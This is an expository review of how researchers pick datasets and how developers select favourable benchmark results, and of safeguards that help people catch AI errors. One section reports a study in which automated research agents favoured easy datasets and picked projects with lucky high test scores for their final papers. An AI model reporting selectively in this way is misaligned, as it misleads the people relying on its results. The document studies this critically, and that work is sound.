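Winning a prize doesn't guarantee that a dataset will be widely used. *Open Datasets in Learning Analytics* (2026) reviewed 204 papers on education technology and found that two datasets that had won a conference prize appeared six times each, while another prize-winner appeared only once.

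Koch and colleagues suggest that natural language processing differs from other fields because text may be easier and cheaper to obtain and label than images, which would let researchers make datasets for their own tasks. They didn't test this, and they note that the field's larger research communities could also explain the difference.

### What researchers say about their choices

Papers rarely explain why their datasets suit the research question. Vente and colleagues found such an explanation in only 8 of 58 recommender-system papers. In the other 50, the authors wrote that their data came from the real world (29 papers), were publicly available (12) or were popular (9). Most datasets in the field come from the real world, so that reason can't explain why a team picked one over another.

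These counts describe what researchers wrote about their choice of dataset, which may differ from their actual reasons. A team may have checked a dataset carefully and left this out of the paper to save space. Another may have picked the first dataset it remembered and later described it as "real-world".

In *BenchmarkCards*, Sokol, Daly and colleagues (2024) asked ten people who had evaluated AI models how they choose benchmarks. The interviewees cared about label quality, the labellers' expertise, and the dataset's size, source, age and licence. One chemistry specialist did not trust labels from people outside chemistry. But they gave some of these answers while reading a sample information sheet with headings for several of the same features, which may have prompted them.

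Interviews also can't rule out availability bias. People who choose among the few datasets that come to mind don't know which ones they didn't remember. They can give good reasons for preferring one remembered dataset to another and still have missed a better one.

In *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) studied a related choice by asking eight computer scientists how they choose language models for their research. Seven relied mainly on recommendations from colleagues and other people they trusted. All three who worked in natural language processing said reviewers expected them to compare their methods with the best existing models, and one called this "a tradition". The five who worked in other areas reported no such pressure.

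Koch and colleagues found that the concentration of dataset use rose more slowly in natural language processing than elsewhere. If reviewers press for standard datasets in the same way, use should be especially concentrated in that field, so reviewers' expectations probably aren't the main reason for the overall trend, though they may still matter. This comparison is only suggestive, because three interviews can't represent a field and the two studies covered different choices in different years.

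An experiment could test the role of memory more directly. Researchers would read a project description and choose a dataset for it. Half would first see a list of suitable datasets, all free and equally easy to download, and the rest would rely on memory. If the list changed their choices, access and cost couldn't be the reason. The experimenters could also change the institution named on some entries to measure the effect of prestige.

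### A popular dataset that hid errors

IJB-A, a US government benchmark, was one of the eight most-used face-recognition datasets in Koch and colleagues' count. In their 2018 study *Gender Shades*, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that about 80% of the people in IJB-A had lighter skin. They built a more balanced dataset from photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three European countries, and used it to test commercial programs that classify faces as male or female. The table shows the results for IBM's program.

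| Group | Share of IJB-A | Share of the new test | Error rate of IBM's program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 4.4% | 21.3% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 16.0% | 25.0% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 20.2% | 23.3% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 59.4% | 30.3% | 0.3% |

The program's overall error rate on the new test was 12.1%. If each group's error rate stayed the same on a test with the popular IJB-A dataset's mix of people, the overall rate would be about 5.1%. Anyone who looked only at that overall rate would miss that the program failed on a third of darker-skinned women.

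This calculation shows how the choice of test can change a result, but it doesn't show that IJB-A caused the program's errors. IJB-A's makers designed it for recognising individuals, not for classifying gender, and a program's training data can also affect which faces it gets wrong.

The choice of data can also change which method looks best. Vente and colleagues cite a comparison in which one recommendation algorithm performed up to 45% better on moderately sized datasets with few ratings per user or item than on denser ones. Popular datasets may not show how such an algorithm would perform for new customers. *Dataset Pruning in RecSys and ML* (2025) notes that all but one version of MovieLens have been pruned, a process that typically removes users or items with few ratings.

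### The case for shared datasets

Using the same dataset makes comparisons between models fairer and more precise. Suppose one model would answer 80% of a large pool of questions correctly and another would answer 82%. If each model gets its own random sample of 1,000 questions, the measured gap between them will typically be off by about 1.8 points, almost as much as the gap itself. If both models answer the same 1,000 questions, and exactly one model is right on 6% of the questions, the typical error falls to about 0.8 points. Using two different datasets would make the comparison even worse, because one might be harder.

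Sharing also saves money and lets more people take part. Koch and colleagues point out that well-funded institutions can pay for collecting and labelling data that everyone then uses. Some datasets require material that few groups can obtain, such as medical records or the logs of self-driving cars. Researchers can establish whether a benchmark is any good only if enough of them work on it.

In *Data Science at the Singularity*, Donoho (2023) credits the rapid progress of AI to shared data, shared code and public challenges in which researchers compete for the best score on the same task. With all three, a researcher can reproduce a new result within minutes and try to improve it. He argues that progress is slower in fields that lack one of them, such as clinical research, where privacy often prevents teams from sharing patient data. This is his opinion rather than a measured finding, and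 the effect of these practices is hard to separate from that of the huge growth in computing power and investment over the same period.

Even if Donoho is right, a field can get these benefits without keeping the same few datasets indefinitely. Each reuse also adds less evidence than a test on new data. *Data Gluttony* (2025) describes a cycle in which one researcher publishes a finding and another tests a related idea on the same data. If the first method succeeded only because of a quirk in the dataset, a similar method will probably succeed for the same reason, which does little to confirm the finding.

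Adding other popular datasets may not solve this problem. *FINALLY* (2026) warns that datasets with different names and subjects can produce similar patterns of results, so several of them may provide little more information than one.

Some developers now check for this overlap. *InfiX-V1* (2026), a report on a language model, describes benchmark suites as "usually inherited by convention". Its developers scored 44 candidate benchmarks on how many of 24 earlier model reports had used them, how stable and reliable their scores were, and how closely their rankings of models matched those of other benchmarks. They kept the most popular ones unless they were redundant, dropped those that were both rarely used and of low quality, and ended up with 23. This method keeps results comparable and removes near-duplicates, but none of its criteria measures how well a benchmark represents the people the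 model will serve or the tasks it will perform.

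## Do developers choose evaluations that favour their own models?

Developers choose which tests to run on their own models and which results to publish. Good results help them win customers, so they have a motive to choose tests and results that favour their models. Outsiders rarely see the results that a developer leaves out, so they cannot easily tell whether developers do this.

### Three explanations for one published figure

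Suppose a company builds a filter to stop dangerous requests from reaching its chatbot. Of 10,000 requests, 100 are dangerous. The filter blocks 60 requests, 57 of them dangerous. The team checks the filter by reading the blocked requests and announces that 95% of them were dangerous. The figure is correct, but the filter let through 43 of the 100 dangerous requests.

In 1987 the psychologists Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha called this approach a positive test strategy, which means checking the cases one expects to have the property in question. They argued that it is often sensible. Here the team finds one mistake for every 20 blocked requests it reads, but it would have to read about 230 allowed requests to find one that the filter should have blocked. However, reading blocked requests can never reveal dangerous requests that the filter missed. To find those, the team needs a set of requests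 it already knows are dangerous.

If the team doesn't notice this gap and takes the 95% as proof that the filter works, it shows confirmation bias. If it also measured the missed requests and left them out of the announcement, it is reporting selectively, which is deliberate. If its customers mainly complain that the filter blocks harmless requests, the 95% may be the figure they need. The announcement would look the same in each case, so an outsider would have to know what else the team measured and why it chose this figure to tell which explanation is right.

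### What developers highlight

Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, recorded the benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted when they announced 139 model releases in 2025. They found 231 benchmarks, of which 63.2% appeared in only one developer's announcements and 38.5% in only one release. The most popular benchmark, problems from the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, appeared in 46.8% of releases, and the tenth most popular in 24.5%. The announcements combined a few common tests with many rare ones, whereas academic papers tend to reuse a few datasets.

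Developers also differed on what they said the same benchmark measures. LiveCodeBench was introduced as a test of coding, but only 53.7% of the releases that used it presented it that way. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai sometimes listed it under reasoning, and xAI moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence".

Some developers highlighted tests they had built themselves. Baack and colleagues counted 36 benchmarks that a developer had at least partly created and then used on its own model, just over half of them from 2025. More recently, Anthropic highlighted its result on BioMysteryBench, a biology test it had built, when it released Claude Fable 5 (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, *GardenBench*, 2026).

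Baack and colleagues conclude that developers use benchmarks as "flexible narrative devices" to position their products in the market. That may be right, but the counts don't prove it, because the 63.2% is a share of benchmarks, not of published results. Suppose five developers each report the same ten benchmarks plus four that nobody else uses. Two thirds of the 30 benchmarks then have only one user, but readers can still compare ten of the 14 results in each announcement with the other developers' results.

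Developers may also report different benchmarks for innocent reasons. The 139 releases include models that produce images, audio or video, which need different tests from chatbots. More than a quarter of the benchmarks came out in 2025, so other developers had little time to adopt them. A developer may build its own test because no existing one covers a new ability. Baack and colleagues looked only at announcements, so they can't say whether a developer published weaker results in its technical documents, or which tests it ran but never mentioned.

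Interviews give more direct evidence about motives. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) examined 186 reports that developers published with their models, and interviewed some developers, for *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* Developers reported little about topics such as bias and environmental impact, and their coverage of both had declined over time. The interviews suggested that developers often give such disclosures low priority unless they help to sell the product or satisfy a regulator. Incentives explain this behaviour without any need to assume a cognitive bias.

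Developers don't always drop a test that makes their models look worse. In July 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a popular benchmark, had official answers that conflicted with published research. Wrong official answers usually lower a good model's score, but according to Baack and colleagues, more than 60% of the year's mentions of the benchmark came after this criticism. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports that experts found flaws in all six physics benchmarks they audited, and that these flaws made leading models look substantially weaker than they were.

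### How selection can create a lead

A developer can make its model look better than an equally good rival by reporting only the benchmarks on which its model scored higher. Suppose it compares the two models on 20 benchmarks, and chance makes their scores differ with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. Its model will score higher on some benchmarks and lower on others, but the average difference across all 20 should be close to zero.

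Now suppose the developer reports only the four benchmarks on which its model did best. In a typical set of 20 independent results, the four highest are about 1.87, 1.41, 1.13 and 0.92 standard deviations above the average. Their mean is 1.33 standard deviations. With a standard deviation of 2 points, that gives an apparent lead of about 2.7 points.

| Benchmarks reported | Expected lead over an equally good model |
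|---|---|
| All 20 | 0 points |
| Best 10 | 1.5 points |
| Best 4 | 2.7 points |
| Best 1 | 3.7 points |

The average of four randomly chosen benchmark results has a standard deviation of 1 point, so a lead of 2.7 points would arise by chance about once in 250 comparisons. When the developer picks its best four, that lead is the expected result, and a reader who assumes the benchmarks were chosen at random would be badly misled. The rival can also pick its own best four, and both companies can then truthfully announce a 2.7-point lead.

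The lead shrinks if luck on one benchmark tends to carry over to others. With a correlation of 0.5 between the differences, the best four benchmarks would give a lead of about 1.9 points. If the developer names the four benchmarks before seeing any scores, this lead disappears on average. But choosing in advance doesn't remove a lead that comes from real strengths. A developer that knows its model is good at coding can commit to four coding tests, and the model will still look better than it would on a broader set.

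Developers can also choose how to run a test. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues cite a case in which Google reported that Gemini scored 71.8% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but independent researchers measured 65.2%. Both used prompts with five worked examples. The gap is more than twice the lead in the calculation above, but other differences in the set-up could explain it, so it doesn't show that Google tried several methods and kept the best.

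### A search for signs of gaming

If developers train their models for the tests they report, or report only the tests that flatter their models, those models should do unusually well on the reported tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) looked for this pattern and found no statistically significant sign of it. Google DeepMind, one of the developers compared, paid for the work and employed two of the five authors.

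Their method places models and benchmarks on a single scale, so that researchers can compare two models that took different tests. It assumes that:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope determines how quickly scores rise with capability. The researchers fitted this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

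To test for gaming, they counted a benchmark as "optimized-for" if any of eight developers had publicly reported a score on it. They compared nine such benchmarks with ten that none of the eight had reported, all from 2024 or later so that the two groups would be similarly difficult. They then estimated each model's capability separately from each group, adding a shared benchmark to keep the scales comparable, and repeated this with different shared benchmarks.

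On average, estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the benchmarks that developers had reported. The best models were improving by about 0.55 units a year, so the gap equals between two and three months of progress. To check whether chance could explain it, Ho and colleagues divided the benchmarks into two groups at random, 100 times for each shared benchmark. Random groups often produced a gap at least as large, with p-values from 0.10 to 0.37.

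But a test with only 19 benchmarks can easily miss a real effect. If the gaps between random groups roughly follow a bell curve, the average p-value of 0.22 implies that the true advantage would have to be about 0.3 to 0.4 units, or six to nine months of progress, for the test to detect it four times out of five. The ten strongest models were all within about 0.2 units of one another, so the test could miss an advantage large enough to reorder all ten.

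Some kinds of gaming would be hard to detect even with more benchmarks. The method estimates each benchmark's difficulty from the same scores, so if every model gained equally from training for a test, the test would mostly look easier. The researchers also pooled all the developers' choices. If each developer reported the tests that suited its own model, the benefits would partly cancel out, because a test that favours one company's model may disadvantage another's.

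The scores show that developers' models have different strengths. Anthropic's Claude models scored higher on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, than their overall capability predicted, and lower on GeoBench, which involves more than text. Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. A company that sells coding tools has a good reason to highlight a coding test, and doing so will also make its model look better.

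### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Developers can select favourable results even on a leaderboard run by an outside organisation. Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by public votes, let developers test unreleased versions in private. In April 2025, Shivalika Singh and colleagues reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4. They argued that a few large companies could test many versions and publish only the best result.

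LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, replied that the paper contained factual errors. It said that every developer was free to submit models, and that it wasn't being unfair to one company if another chose to submit more.

Equal access doesn't remove the effect of selection. Suppose 27 versions are equally good, and chance typically moves each one's rating by 10 points. The highest-rated version will appear about 20 points better than it really is. New votes after the release would gradually correct this error, so how much of it remains depends on whether the published rating still includes the private votes. But if the versions really differ in how much voters like them, the chosen one will keep its advantage. A company that can afford to build 27 versions will then have a better chance of finding one that voters like, even if that version is no more accurate than the others.

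Meta had already drawn criticism that month for a clearer case. It promoted Llama 4 with a high Chatbot Arena score, but the score came from an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the version it released for public download. LMArena changed its rules and said that Meta should have made this clearer. Choosing a special version for a leaderboard is a deliberate decision, so it is better evidence of strategy than of confirmation bias.

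### Do automated research systems pick easy tests?

Researchers can't easily run experiments on how companies choose benchmarks, but they can test how software that plans and carries out research chooses them. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two such systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, on a task they invented so that the systems couldn't recognise it from their training data. In the task, a program has to work out a hidden rule about sequences of coloured shapes.

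They made 20 datasets for the task, from easy to extremely hard, and gave them meaningless names in a random order. Each system had to pick four to evaluate its own method on. In one condition, they also gave it the best previous score on each dataset, which was higher for the easier ones.

Agent Laboratory used the first four datasets on the list in 82.4% of 945 runs. Random selection would pick exactly those four about once in 4,845 runs. Hiding the previous scores made little difference, so the system was apparently following the order of the list. The AI Scientist v2 chose easy datasets 47.1% of the time with the previous scores visible and 18.0% with them hidden, which is close to the 20% expected from random selection.

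Luo and colleagues treat the system's preference for easy datasets, those with high previous scores, as a sign of inappropriate selection. But preferring these datasets isn't the same as preferring those that favour its own method. The system chose the datasets before running any experiments, so it couldn't have known where its method would do well, and a high previous score leaves less room for a new method to set a record.

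A second experiment tested how the systems select projects once they have the results. The researchers took five completed projects from each system and reversed their test scores, so that the project with the best results in training now had the worst test score. Both systems still tended to select projects with high test scores for the final paper, even when their other results were weak. This has the same problem as reporting the best four of 20 benchmarks, because a high test score may be partly luck. The experiment also shows that selective reporting can arise without a commercial motive or a human bias. Both systems ran on models that are now out of date, so newer ones may behave differently.

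### Do benchmarks measure what their names suggest?

Developers have more freedom to choose a flattering test when it's unclear what each test measures. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Baack and colleagues found problems with the construct validity of the five most popular benchmarks of general knowledge and reasoning. For example, GPQA Diamond contains only chemistry, physics and biology questions. All five benchmarks distinguish knowledge from reasoning without defining the difference. At least one of the five appeared in 74.5% of announcements.

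In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested construct validity statistically by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They dropped eight benchmarks because the models' scores were too close together or the answer formats caused problems. If two benchmarks measure the same ability, they should rank the models in a similar order, and benchmarks for different abilities should agree less.

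Model rankings on reasoning tests matched rankings on other reasoning tests about as well as they matched rankings on knowledge tests. Desai and colleagues also compared three scoring formats: multiple choice, written answers that must match a fixed answer, and written answers that another AI grades. A shared format predicted how similar two benchmarks' rankings were about twice as strongly as whether the benchmarks were meant to measure the same thing.

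These results don't prove that reasoning and knowledge are the same ability in AI models. Students who do well in physics often do well in history too, although the exams test different things. Models with more training may likewise be better at everything.

The results for BBQ, a widely used test of social bias, are harder to dismiss. In a typical question, a model is told that Maria and John often go to the gym together and is asked who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might answer "John" because of a stereotype or because it reasons poorly. Models' rankings on BBQ accuracy were more closely related to their rankings on reasoning tests than to their rankings on other bias tests.

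Desai and colleagues note that BBQ is often the only bias benchmark reported in recent commercial releases. A developer whose new model scores better on BBQ because it reasons better could therefore announce in good faith that the model is less biased. The developer would be mistaken about what the test measures, and the mistake would favour its product even though nobody had hidden a result.

How good a model looks can also depend on which of two valid safety tests its developer reports. Refusal benchmarks measure how often a model declines harmful requests, and over-refusal benchmarks measure how well it avoids declining harmless ones. Models that did better on the first type tended to do worse on the second. A developer can therefore make a very cautious model look good by reporting only refusal results, or a permissive one by reporting only over-refusal results.

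### Choosing questions that models had missed

The people who write a benchmark can change its results by choosing the questions. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gives an extreme example in which two models can each solve half of the tasks in a field. If a test includes only tasks that model A solves and model B fails, A scores 100% and B scores 0%.

A less extreme but common practice is to choose questions that existing models get wrong, which makes a test harder and therefore more useful for measuring progress. According to Wohnig and colleagues, the organisers of Humanity's Last Exam kept only questions that five particular models had failed. This puts those five at a disadvantage against any model that wasn't used to select the questions.

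Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) used a similar filter in *Humanity's First Exam* for questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture without steam rising from them. They kept a question only if at least one model on a panel got it wrong at least once in four tries. They also dropped questions that fewer than three of four people could answer, and removed others after checking for errors. This left 544 questions in 136 groups of four close variants.

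The five best of 18 newer models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The same five answered all four variants in a group correctly, four times each, for an average of 85.8% of the groups. A model that was right 97% of the time and made its mistakes independently would get 16 answers in a row right 61% of the time. The models did better than this because their mistakes clustered on particular questions.

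Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that neither figure measures how often these models fail on simple questions in general. Suppose the panel had missed 500 of 10,000 simple questions, and a newer model got 4% of those 500 wrong but only 0.1% of the other 9,500. Its error rate would be 4% on a test made from the missed questions but about 0.3% on all 10,000.

The filters also affected the comparison with people. Individuals were right 80.3% of the time on the 315 questions that the researchers first gave to people, and 90.8% of the time on the 136 of these that passed the checks, partly because the researchers had removed the questions that people found hardest. The final test therefore contains questions that suit people and that at least one model had missed. The best models still scored higher on a single try than people. Nobody measured whether people could answer correctly 16 times in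 a row.

Google built the test, but OpenAI's models took the top two places. The make-up of the panel may have contributed. The panel eventually included three models from Google, three from Anthropic and only one from OpenAI, so more of the questions probably reflect weaknesses of Google's and Anthropic's models. If newer models share some of their predecessors' weaknesses, the filter would favour OpenAI. Google's Gemini models also generated many of the pictures and graded the answers, which could have favoured Google. Kelly and colleagues had a Claude model review the answers marked wrong, and it flagged only about 3% as possibly correct.

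The choice of score seems to have changed the results more than the choice of grader did. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on a single try and by 29.4 points when every answer in a group had to be right. About 4 of those 29 points came from questions Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer, which the researchers counted as failures. A company could reasonably report the single-try score for a chatbot whose users can ask again, and the stricter score for software that has to work unattended.

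## Which safeguards help people catch AI errors?

A safeguard can make people accept fewer AI errors by making them accept less AI advice overall. To test one fairly, researchers therefore have to count the good advice people reject as well as the errors they catch, and record how much time the safeguard takes.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

In a decide-first procedure, a person studies the case and records an answer before seeing the AI's, then keeps or changes their own. This is meant to prevent anchoring on the AI. It doesn't address false confirmation, because a person who records a wrong answer and then sees the AI give the same one has even less reason to look again.

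In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three ways to make people think before they accept an AI's advice. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient to remove in three quarters of the meals. Some people had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait 30 seconds for it, and some saw it only if they clicked a button. Others saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately.

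When the AI was wrong, people picked the right ingredient to remove 27% of the time with the three slower designs and 8% of the time with immediate advice. People without AI picked correctly 49% of the time. But across all meals, accuracy was almost the same with the slower designs (57%) as with immediate advice (56%). This implies that when the AI was right, accuracy was lower with the slower designs (about 67%) than with immediate advice (about 72%). People also found the slower designs more complex to use.

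The 27% combines all three designs, which did not differ significantly, so it doesn't measure how well deciding first works by itself. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) tested deciding first separately in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*. They asked 150 people to judge from witness statements whether the defendants in three criminal cases were probably guilty. A supposed AI gave the right assessment in the first two cases and the wrong one in the last.

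In the last case, where the AI's assessment was wrong, 66% of people who judged before seeing it were right, compared with 37% of those who judged after seeing it. The people who had judged first then saw the assessment and could confirm or change their answer. After this step only 43% of them were right, so most of the advantage was lost. Few adopted the AI's verdict outright (10 of 74), but 32 settled on a "medium" probability of guilt, which was also wrong. In the other two cases, the AI's assessment was correct and seeing it helped. Of the people who had seen it, 63% judged both cases correctly, compared with 35% of those who hadn't yet.

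Experts may have the opposite problem and rarely change their answers after seeing the AI's. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's answers from the start, and eight had to record their own first. When the AI reported a finding, radiologists who saw its answers from the start agreed with it 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who decided first. The latter group changed only 5% of the diagnoses on which they had disagreed with the AI.

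This stubbornness probably made them somewhat less accurate. The AI was right on 94% of all findings and the decide-first group on 90%, and the group's final answers matched the AI's 89% of the time. Each finding was either present or absent, so these figures imply that the AI was right in about two thirds of the disagreements.

People who decide before seeing the AI's answer can become more attached to their own view, because the answer they recorded acts as an anchor. Changing it also means admitting a mistake and reopening work that seemed finished. Fogliato and colleagues cite research in which people who reversed a decision felt more regret, even though reversing led to better outcomes.

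Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on the AI's accuracy. On the findings that radiologists usually agree about, deciding first raised accuracy from 62% to 66% when the AI was wrong and lowered it from 96% to 94% when the AI was right. If those differences are real, deciding first improves average accuracy only when the AI is right less than two thirds of the time. The same calculation for Buçinca and colleagues' slower designs gives a threshold of about 79%. An organisation with a more accurate AI might still want people to decide first if missing the AI's errors would be much worse than rejecting its good advice.

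People who decide before seeing an AI's answer can still change their minds often. In the trial in *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), 70 physicians worked on difficult diagnoses with a version of GPT-4. Some saw its analysis first. Others answered first, then saw a list of where they and the AI agreed and disagreed, and chose whether to revise their answers. In the second group, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

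Overall, physicians who answered first scored 75% before seeing the AI and 82% afterwards. Those who saw the AI first scored 85%, and the AI alone scored 87%. The gap between 82% and 85% could be due to chance, but physicians who saw the AI first scored about 9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. Answering first added about a minute to cases that took around eleven minutes, though this difference could also be due to chance. The radiologists in Fogliato and colleagues' study took about the same time with either procedure.

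The trial also exposed a problem specific to chatbots. Physicians who made their diagnoses before using the AI pasted them into the chat along with the case, and the AI seems to have anchored on those diagnoses, despite instructions to analyse the case independently. In a sample of 29 such cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when those diagnoses weren't in the chat. Anyone who wants an independent opinion should therefore record their own answer elsewhere and give the chatbot only the facts of the case.

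### Reminders that the AI can be wrong

A warning takes almost no effort to add and is meant to reduce automation bias by prompting people to check the AI's advice. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested warnings in three experiments with 616 people, who sorted images of fictional tissue samples by whether dark or light cells were more common. For most participants, an AI gave advice on the first 60 images and was wrong on ten of them, all with the same mix of colours. Participants then sorted 25 more images without the AI. The table shows how often people misclassified images with the mix that the AI got wrong.

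| What people heard about AI | Errors with the AI on | Errors after it was off |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: no accuracy information | 29% | 19% |
| Experiment 1: "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| Experiment 1: "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| Experiment 2: no warning | 30% | 28% |
| Experiment 2: general warning | 17% | 14% |
| Experiment 3: no warning | 35% | 24% |
| Experiment 3: general warning | 32% | 15% |
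| Experiment 3: general warning, AI off throughout | 4% (first 60 images) | 6% |

The general warning was that AI systems can be biased and make wrong recommendations. It reduced errors in the second experiment but had no significant effect in the third while the AI was on. The third experiment had a margin of error of about 12 points, so it can't rule out a benefit as large as the one in the second. Even so, people who received both the warning and the AI's advice made eight times as many errors as people who worked alone.

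Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning helped people avoid repeating the AI's mistakes after the AI was turned off. Their evidence from the third experiment is that the unwarned group differed significantly from people who had never had AI advice, while the warned group did not. But testing the warning's effect requires comparing the warned and unwarned groups directly, and those two groups didn't differ significantly. They also recommend highlighting an AI's error rate instead of its accuracy, although the difference in results between the wordings "20% wrong" and "80% correct" could easily be due to chance.

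In the third experiment, 81% of the people who weren't warned that the AI made mistakes noticed errors anyway. They estimated the error rate at 19% on average, close to the true 17%, but they couldn't tell from this rate which answers to reject.

The warnings didn't reduce accuracy on the other images, but those were so easy that people rarely got them wrong. A warning could do more harm on a harder task, where people need the good advice. Vicente and Matute cite a 2024 study in which a warning about bias made people less likely to trust a fair model.

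### Training with examples of failure

Besides warning people that an AI makes errors, training can show them the kinds of cases in which it fails. Suppose a program makes 10 errors on 100 slides, 8 of them on the 20 slides with an unusual stain. A pathologist who knows only the overall 10% error rate and has time to recheck 20 slides would have to choose them at random, and would find about 2 of the errors. A pathologist who knows about the stain could recheck those 20 slides and find 8.

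The evidence for such training is mostly indirect. In Nourani and colleagues' experiment with cooking videos, people who first saw the tool's weaknesses made fewer mistakes but later underestimated its strengths. Vicente and Matute also cite a 2023 study by Vered and colleagues, in which people followed an AI's wrong advice even after learning about its limitations. Those who started with a bad impression of the AI were more reluctant to accept its advice, but this doesn't show that they could tell good advice from bad.

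A better test would train one group on failures from a particular kind of case and another group on a random mix of failures. If targeted training works, people who receive it should reject more wrong advice on that kind of case without rejecting more good advice elsewhere. Trainers would have to update the examples whenever the developer changed the model. The effects of training may also wear off before people need them. Buçinca and colleagues report that prompting doctors as they make a decision has improved diagnosis more than courses about bias have.

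### A second independent reader

Hospitals already use a second reader to catch mistakes in some kinds of screening. Two people examine the same image separately, and a third person or a meeting settles any disagreement, a step called arbitration. If each reader misses 20 of 100 tumours and their mistakes are independent, on average they will both miss the same tumour in only 4 cases.

An AI can undermine this protection by misleading both readers in the same way. Suppose that when the AI wrongly labels tumours "normal", the label makes each reader miss half of them. Even if the readers' mistakes are otherwise independent, both will miss 25 in 100 of those tumours. A single reader working without AI would have missed fewer. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, a study of AI that checks photographs of the back of the eye, makes the related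 point that arbitration corrects the AI's errors only when the human readers don't share them, since there is nothing to arbitrate when everyone agrees.

Keeping radiologists' judgments independent of AI can be difficult in practice. According to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, radiologists could see in their worklist whether the AI had tagged an examination as normal. Some read all the "normal" examinations in the AI-supported software, then switched to other software for the rest, partly because doubtful cases were easier to discuss if everyone had marked them in the same program. The tags therefore affected which software they used before they had examined the images, though this doesn't show that the tags biased their diagnoses.

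A clinic could keep the second reading independent by hiding the AI's answer and the first reader's answer until the second reader has finished. This roughly doubles the reading time, so it makes most sense where a missed error would be serious.

### Showing uncertainty

An AI that reports its confidence can show people where to look for errors, which a general warning can't do. This helps only if its confidence tends to be lower when it is wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reports an experiment that tested this with 110 people in five groups. In four of the groups, the AI was right 66% of the time, but the groups differed in how well its confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones. People's accuracy after the AI's advice ranged from 67% to 78% across these four groups, and was higher when the AI's confidence made this distinction better.

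People in the fifth group also reached 78% accuracy, although their AI was right only 55% of the time. They had been right 57% of the time before seeing its advice, and could hardly have improved this much unless the AI's confidence was a good guide to when to follow it. With only 21 to 23 people in each group, the exact figures are uncertain.

A confidence label isn't always enough. In one of Buçinca and colleagues' immediate-advice designs, the AI also stated its confidence whenever it was unsure, but people did not do significantly better than with an explanation alone. The experiments on hedging showed that signs of doubt can also make people reject correct answers.

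Showing people an AI's two most likely answers can also signal its uncertainty. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) describes a test of this on 122 questions where a model had low confidence. Seeing both answers made people more accurate on the 46 questions the model had got right, but not meaningfully more accurate on the 76 it had got wrong. In another condition, people answered smaller parts of each question without seeing the model's answer. Their accuracy stayed close to its unaided level on both sets, so this method avoided over-reliance but also lost the benefit of the model's help.

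### Asking for reasons against the AI's answer

One remedy for confirmation bias is to make people look for a reason the AI could be wrong before they accept its answer.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested two exercises with 214 people who used an AI for writing tasks. The AI produced a plan and a draft. Before reviewing the draft, one group had to identify hidden assumptions in the plan. A plan to summarise product reviews might assume that all the reviews are genuine. A second group had to work out what would happen if a key step changed, a third did both exercises, and a control group did neither.

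Looking for assumptions reduced over-reliance the most and didn't make the task feel more demanding. Adding the exercise about changing a step brought no further benefit and may have been worse than doing only one exercise. People thought changing a step was more helpful, so an organisation that asked its staff which exercise to use might pick the less effective one.

People can also ask the chatbot for objections to its answer, but a chatbot that follows instructions will produce objections to right and wrong answers alike, so getting some is no evidence that the answer is wrong. Asking helps only if the person can judge how good the objections are, and Palod and colleagues' small experiment with two-sided arguments couldn't establish that people do this well.

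### Planting errors to test reviewers

An organisation usually can't tell how many errors its reviewers miss, because nobody has found those errors. It can estimate the number by planting errors and counting how many the reviewers miss. Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024) propose a similar exercise in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* to test whether people can recognise mistakes in AI advice, and argue that it should become a standard part of risk management.

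The organisation mixes outputs that contain known errors into the reviewers' normal work and records how many they catch. It then removes any that they missed before someone acts on them. Suppose reviewers catch 60 of 100 planted errors and also find 30 real ones. If both kinds are equally hard to spot, the reviewers found about 60% of the real errors too:

estimated real errors = 30 ÷ 0.6 = 50

About 20 real errors therefore remain in the approved work. The true total could easily be from about 36 to 64 by chance alone.

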